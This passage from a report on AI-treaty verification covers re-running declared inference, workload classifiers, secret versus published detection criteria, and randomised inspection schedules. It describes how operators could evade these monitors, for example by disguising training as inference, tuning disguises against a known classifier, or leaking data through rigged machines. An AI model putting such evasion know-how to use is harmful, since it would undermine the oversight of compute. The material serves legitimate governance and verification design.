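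Re-execution works best if the same computation always gives the same answer. But AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order can change with the number of requests a server handles together, so an honest re-run may produce slightly different numbers and occasionally a different word.

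Cankaya argues that exact re-runs are possible if the operator records the type of chip, the weights, the software, how it divided the model among chips, and the batch size at every forward pass. Cankaya reports doing this for a 4-billion-parameter model, using software not yet optimised for speed. A production service that spreads a much larger model over many chips would be a harder test.

The rate at which honest records fail to reproduce matters because hidden training would produce so few false ones. At 21 checks a day, a verifier makes about 7,700 a year. If 0.1% of honest records failed, they would cause about eight mismatches, compared with three from a hidden run at the treaty's limit. Accepting near matches would reduce the honest failures, but it might let an operator answer requests with a version of the declared model that needs less compute and train on the chips this freed.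 Without that tolerance, the verifier would have to investigate every mismatch, and Cankaya wants both sides to agree in advance on how to distinguish faults from deliberately false records.

Confidentiality is a problem because the records contain customers' conversations, and re-running them requires the model's weights. Cankaya's design keeps both inside the facility, but machines that the verifier controls process them. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from these machines could matter. A machine rigged to leak information could reveal one bit just by giving a wrong result and blocking the verdict, so the two sides would also have to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

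Nobody has run the whole system, even in a small facility. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration version of the tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. They designed the tap for sites with 100,000 chips or more, but it covers only traffic entering or leaving the site. Checking declared training would require either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the much faster links inside it.

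The design also relies on continuous physical security, which means watching the cables, the perimeter and everyone who enters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Cameras and sensors would have to cover the time between inspections.

### What a classifier adds

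A classifier can help the verifier choose which records to re-run. Suppose it catches 43% of hidden training and wrongly flags 3% of honest work, roughly the chip-counter classifier's results on its hardest disguise. False records would then be about 14 times as common among the flagged records as in the whole set, so checking one or two flagged records a day could be as effective as checking 21 at random. The verifier should still check some records at random, in case the operator has a disguise that the classifier never flags.

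Classifiers and power sensors also cover chips with no declared work to re-run. If an operator declares a thousand chips idle, no records exist for those hours. But a chip that is training draws far more power than an idle one, so the verifier can spot a false declaration without having to recognise training.

The two methods make each other's weaknesses harder to exploit. An operator that dilutes training with real inference must still explain what the chips were doing during the training. If it declares them idle, their power draw contradicts this, and if it declares extra inference, it needs outputs that a re-run would reproduce. It could also claim that the real inference took longer than it did. To catch that, the verifier could time the same work on the same type of chip, although Cankaya says research on this kind of resource accounting is still unpublished.

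Two checks that each miss 10% of hidden runs would together miss 1% only if their failures were independent. Small LoRA runs would probably break that independence, because they are among the hardest to detect with sensors and need so little computing that they could also fit within the error in the accounts.

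## Secret or published detection criteria

A verifier must decide how much to tell the operator about its detection methods. In the last round of their experiments, Rahman and Tajdari let the evaders study the classifier's internals. They call this "a disaster scenario for governance" and compare it to a developer infiltrating the regulator, stealing the classifier and arranging its training to evade that classifier. In a worse case, they add, the developer would also replace the classifier with a backdoored version.

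Gargiulo, one of the two researchers behind the current-probe experiments, replies that nobody would need to steal the detector under an agreement between states that distrust each other. Each side would insist on inspecting it before accepting its results, so the operator would get a copy through the agreement itself. On this view, treaty designers should assume that an evader normally knows the detector, and should plan on the 43% and 87% that the classifier achieved against unfamiliar white-box disguises.

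The two sides are closer than this suggests. Rahman and Tajdari have invited others to attack their classifier, and they also want more white-box rounds to find out whether a fully informed evader can always avoid detection and how much speed it would lose. The two sides disagree about what an operator will know once a classifier is in use.

### The case for secrecy

The argument for secrecy holds only if an operator needs to know the detection rule to tune a disguise to it, the verifier can keep the rule secret, and an alarm from a secret rule can still support an accusation.

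Volkswagen's diesel cars show how a cheater can exploit a predictable test. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused the company of installing software that turned emissions controls on during testing and off on the road. Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press that critics had called the agency's tests predictable and outdated, which made cheating relatively easy. Researchers at West Virginia University found the problem by testing cars on the road. The EPA then added new tests and refused to describe them to carmakers, who "don't need to know," one of its officials said, according to Good Morning America's *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal*.

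But an operator that doesn't know the verifier's rule may still be able to build its own detector and tune a disguise against it. The necessary probe is cheap, and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings. The choice of algorithm may not matter much. Rahman and Tajdari's random forest was 98.2% accurate, and a different kind of tree-based classifier they trained on the same data was 98.1% accurate.

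Relying on a home-built detector is risky, though. Kimpson made new recordings following Gargiulo and Kulp's published design and trained a copy of their classifier on them. The copy detected only 0.6% of the samples from his least visible hidden run, but the version that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained on disguises caught that run. An operator who trusted the copy would have set off an alarm. An operator could reduce this risk by building several detectors and using only disguises that fool all of them.

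Keeping the rule secret for years would also be hard. Suppose 50 inspectors, engineers and officials know it, and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in any year. The chance of at least one leak within five years is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Nuclear inspectors have apparently had such a leak. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025), the agency obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask. Iran called the content, tone and scope of the agency's report "highly objectionable" in comments the IAEA published.

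Even without a leak, an operator can learn about the detection criteria from how the verifier reacts. If every alarm leads to questions, the operator can note which kinds of permitted work prompt them. The verifier could hide the pattern by delaying some questions and asking others at random, but it would then spend inspectors' time on operators it doesn't suspect. Some parts of a detector can't be secret. Kimpson's monitor, for example, compares new readings with a reference recording of the operator's declared work, and the operator knows what that work was.

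If a verifier announces that a secret classifier has flagged a site, the accused state can reply that the classifier is wrong or that its rival invented the alarm, and other governments cannot tell who is right. Baker and colleagues see the same weakness in evidence from intelligence agencies, which is harder for third parties to check.

A secret rule could still help the verifier decide where to look. Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. A secret classifier could pick records for the verifier to re-run, and any mismatch would be evidence that all sides could examine. If the re-run found no mismatch, the alarm alone would persuade few people.

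Secrecy therefore seems most practical for a cloud provider that monitors its tenants. The provider doesn't need their approval of the detector, and it can question a customer or end a contract without convincing a foreign government. Its regulator might still want to inspect the detector, though. Between rival states, the party most likely to cheat would also have to approve the detector.

### The case for publication

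In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, an idea now called Kerckhoffs's principle. This is practical because an army can replace a stolen key much faster than a whole cipher system. A classifier is more like the system than the key, because if a secret classifier leaked, the verifier would need to design, train and test a new one.

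Publishing a detector doesn't make it meet the standard the principle sets. An attacker who knows how a good modern cipher works must still find the key, and a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An operator facing a published classifier may have nothing left to guess, because it can privately test its disguises against an exact copy of the classifier.

A published detector must therefore make evasion expensive even for someone who knows everything about it. Gargiulo hopes that openness will push designers towards physical signatures that an operator can hide only by giving up real computation. The simulations by Kimpson and colleagues offer some support. Their operator knew the detector and its threshold, but the most effective disguise still needed 93% more compute in a small training experiment. Gargiulo accepts that needing extra compute might not stop someone who can pay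 for it and is willing to wait.

The strongest argument for publishing the criteria is that states may not accept secret ones. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that there may be no organisation that all parties would trust to inspect their AI programmes in depth. It proposes using open-source monitoring hardware, whose design every party could check for backdoors. A companion paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), suggests building on open designs for security chips, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra. The proposed hardware would accept updates, so a verifier could improve a published detector after learning of a new disguise. But if both sides had to inspect each update before installation, the operator would have time to prepare for it.

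Publishing the criteria also lets outsiders test the classifier. A verifier that keeps its classifier secret must rely on testers it trusts, who may not think of the disguises that a stranger would try. Baker and colleagues want companies, intelligence agencies and participants in a public contest to try to break verification proposals before anyone depends on them.

A public threshold also protects the operator. A verifier that could change a secret threshold at will could lower it for a rival to create a pretext for intrusive inspections, or raise it for an ally. An honest company that knows the detection rule can also test its own workloads. If overnight document processing, for example, would set off an alarm, the company can reschedule the work or explain it in advance.

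This benefit to honest parties appears in research on strategic classification, which studies rules that people try to game, such as credit scores. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error from hiding a rule, and gives conditions under which it is positive, so that the decision-maker should publish. One reason secrecy can backfire is that applicants who must guess a lender's rule are harder to predict, which makes it harder for the lender to set the bar to account for their responses.

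*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) extends the analysis to people who respond to past rules because they can't observe the current one. In one of its results, secrecy multiplies the upper bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ reflects how heavily people rely on older rules, so the bound is ten times as high when γ is 0.9. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, not a forecast of actual mistakes.

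Secret criteria can be unfair as well as inaccurate. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes work in which people infer a hidden rule from the scores of others like them, so groups that see fewer examples do worse. Similarly, a state with dozens of monitored sites would learn more about a secret classifier than a small company with one site.

These models don't settle whether a treaty verifier should publish its criteria, because a lender faces many applicants, most of whom can change their records only slightly, while a verifier may face one state that can redesign its whole operation. The models do show that, before publishing, the verifier needs to know how far an operator can alter its readings at a given cost. So far, researchers have measured that for only a few disguises.

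### Publishing the odds but not the dates

As a middle course, Gargiulo proposes that the verifier publish what it measures and the algorithm that judges the results, including the thresholds, but keep secret when and where it will measure. The schedule would serve as the key does in Kerckhoffs's principle. If it leaked, the verifier could draw new random numbers to make another schedule and keep the same detector.

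The reasoning comes from inspection games, a branch of game theory that began in the 1960s with Cold War arms control. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) extends statistical testing to cases where someone is trying to avoid detection. A state that intends to cheat will choose the violation that the test is least likely to reveal. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose their actions at random. Otherwise, the state could cheat between predictable inspections, and the inspector could time inspections to catch predictable violations.

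Choosing inspection days at random is not enough if the state can count the visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes an early game by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector spreads a fixed number of inspections over a larger number of days and the state cheats at most once. The smallest interesting version has two days and one inspection. Suppose the state scores 1 for cheating unnoticed, −1 for getting caught and 0 for complying.

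If the inspector comes on the first day with probability p, cheating that day is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p to the state. Waiting is worth p, because a first-day visit leaves the second day safe for cheating, and without one the state should comply. The inspector does best by making the two options equal:

1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3.

The state can then expect a score of 1/3. If the inspector tossed a coin to choose the day, the state could expect 1/2 by waiting.

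The inspector can do better still by tossing a separate coin each day. This also averages one visit, but the operator can no longer learn anything about the second day from the first, so cheating on either day is worth 0. However, the inspector must sometimes pay for two visits. A real verifier should likewise decide each day independently instead of working through a fixed annual quota that the operator can watch run out.

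Publishing the chance of an inspection can strengthen deterrence. Suppose a state gains G from an undetected violation, loses L if caught, and will be caught with probability q. Cheating doesn't pay if

q × L > (1 − q) × G.

A state that doesn't know q may underestimate it and cheat anyway. In *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, Avenhaus and Okada (1992) study an inspector who announces the procedure in advance. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, the state then complies, even though the inspector sometimes raises false alarms. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) likewise describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces legal behaviour.

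### Twenty days chosen at random

Suppose an operator trains on 10% of days, and the verifier can afford to examine 20 days closely. If the verifier publishes the dates, the operator trains on other days and the verifier never catches it. If the dates are secret and random, and the verifier always recognises training on a day it examines, the chance of catching at least one training day is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

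By the inequality above, cheating would then pay only if the gain were more than about seven times the loss.

The formula treats each examined day as an independent draw. If the verifier instead chose 20 different days from a 100-day period with 10 training days, its chance of picking at least one training day would be just over 90%. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), which applies the same method to satellites, compares this to drawing from an urn without putting anything back.

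Detection on the day won't be perfect. If the verifier recognises training on a share d of the training days it examines, the chance becomes

1 − (1 − 0.1 × d)²⁰.

| Training days recognised when examined | Chance of at least one detection in 20 days | Examined days needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88% | 29 |
| 87% | 84% | 33 |
| 50% | 64% | 59 |
| 10% | 18% | 299 |

The 87% matches what the simulated facility meter achieved over a day against its most effective disguise. But the formula also assumes that a disguise might work one day and fail the next. In those simulations, 25 of the 200 disguised runs would probably have escaped however long the verifier watched. If the operator used the same disguise throughout, the chance of catching it in 20 days would be about 0.875 × 88% = 77%, and watching for longer could never raise it above 87.5%. Measuring at random times helps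 catch an operator who avoids measurement, but it doesn't help if the detector can't distinguish the disguised training from inference.

False alarms also accumulate. At the rate of 0.15% a day measured in the same simulations, about 3% of honest operators would set off at least one alarm in 20 examined days, and at a rate of 1% a day, 18% would.

As with random re-runs of declared work, the operator gains nothing by spreading the training out. Suppose a run needs 14 full days of a site's computing, and each day has a 20 in 365 chance of selection. The verifier then has about a 55% chance of examining at least one training day, whether the operator trains for two weeks straight or for one day a month.

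#### Choosing after the fact

Even an unannounced inspection would give an operator too much warning, because software can stop a training job within seconds. The surprise has to be in which past days the verifier examines, since the operator can no longer change what it did on them. A sealed sensor could record every day, or the operator could submit hashes of its records, as in Cankaya's design, and the verifier would choose the days later.

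If a detector takes little compute to run, the verifier can apply it to every recording and has no schedule to keep secret. Random selection is useful for checks that need scarcer resources, such as re-running declared work or sending people to trace cables.

The operator also needs protection from a verifier that claims its choices are random but uses them to harass a rival. At the start of the year, the verifier could pick a long random number and publish only its hash. The operator would then contribute its own random number, and a public formula would turn the two into a list of dates. The verifier couldn't choose the dates because it committed to its number before seeing the operator's, and the operator couldn't work them out without the verifier's number. At the end of the year, the verifier would reveal its number so anyone could check the list.

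### What nuclear inspectors publish

Nuclear inspections already combine public methods with unpredictable timing. The IAEA has published its approach to research reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants and other facilities. It also publishes how quickly it aims to detect a diversion of nuclear material. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these goals determine how often inspectors visit. For highly enriched uranium, the IAEA (2025) aims to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, within one month.

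However, the agency schedules some inspections at random dates and times and gives the site only short notice, according to *Random Inspection Planning For Misuse Detection In Safeguards* (Krieger, Bevill and colleagues, 2021). It uses them to check that declared facilities aren't serving undeclared purposes. An AI verifier would want to check something similar at a data centre that claims only to serve models. The agency still gives advance notice of many other inspections.

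*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) explains that short notice leaves a state less time to remove evidence, and that random selection of places, times and items saves inspectors work without revealing which items they will leave unchecked. In January 2023, inspectors on a surprise visit to Iran's Fordow enrichment plant found modifications that Iran should have reported, according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

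Some nuclear plants also use a method much like choosing recordings after the fact. In *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) propose catching undeclared production at enrichment plants by combining video cameras and random visits with a secure electronic "mailbox", in which the operator declares the plant's status every day. The operator must commit to each declaration before knowing whether inspectors will come to check it. In *Modification of Short Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility*, Kumakura reports that Japanese factories making fuel from low-enriched uranium use mailboxes with random inspections.

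The record supports the middle course as a practical arrangement between inspectors and states, but it doesn't prove that a published workload classifier would work. Nuclear inspectors can count and measure material whose physical properties don't change when an operator learns the inspection methods, but an operator who has read a classifier's code can alter a training workload to evade detection.

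Uranium also stays in the plant long enough for someone to check it. Kumakura describes inspection plans that account for how long each item remains on site, since inectors can't check one that has already left. For AI, the equivalent is how long the operator must keep the records behind its hashes. If it could delete them after a week, a verifier who learned of a new disguise a month later would have nothing to re-run. Keeping them for years would preserve the evidence but would also create a large archive of customers' conversations that could be stolen.
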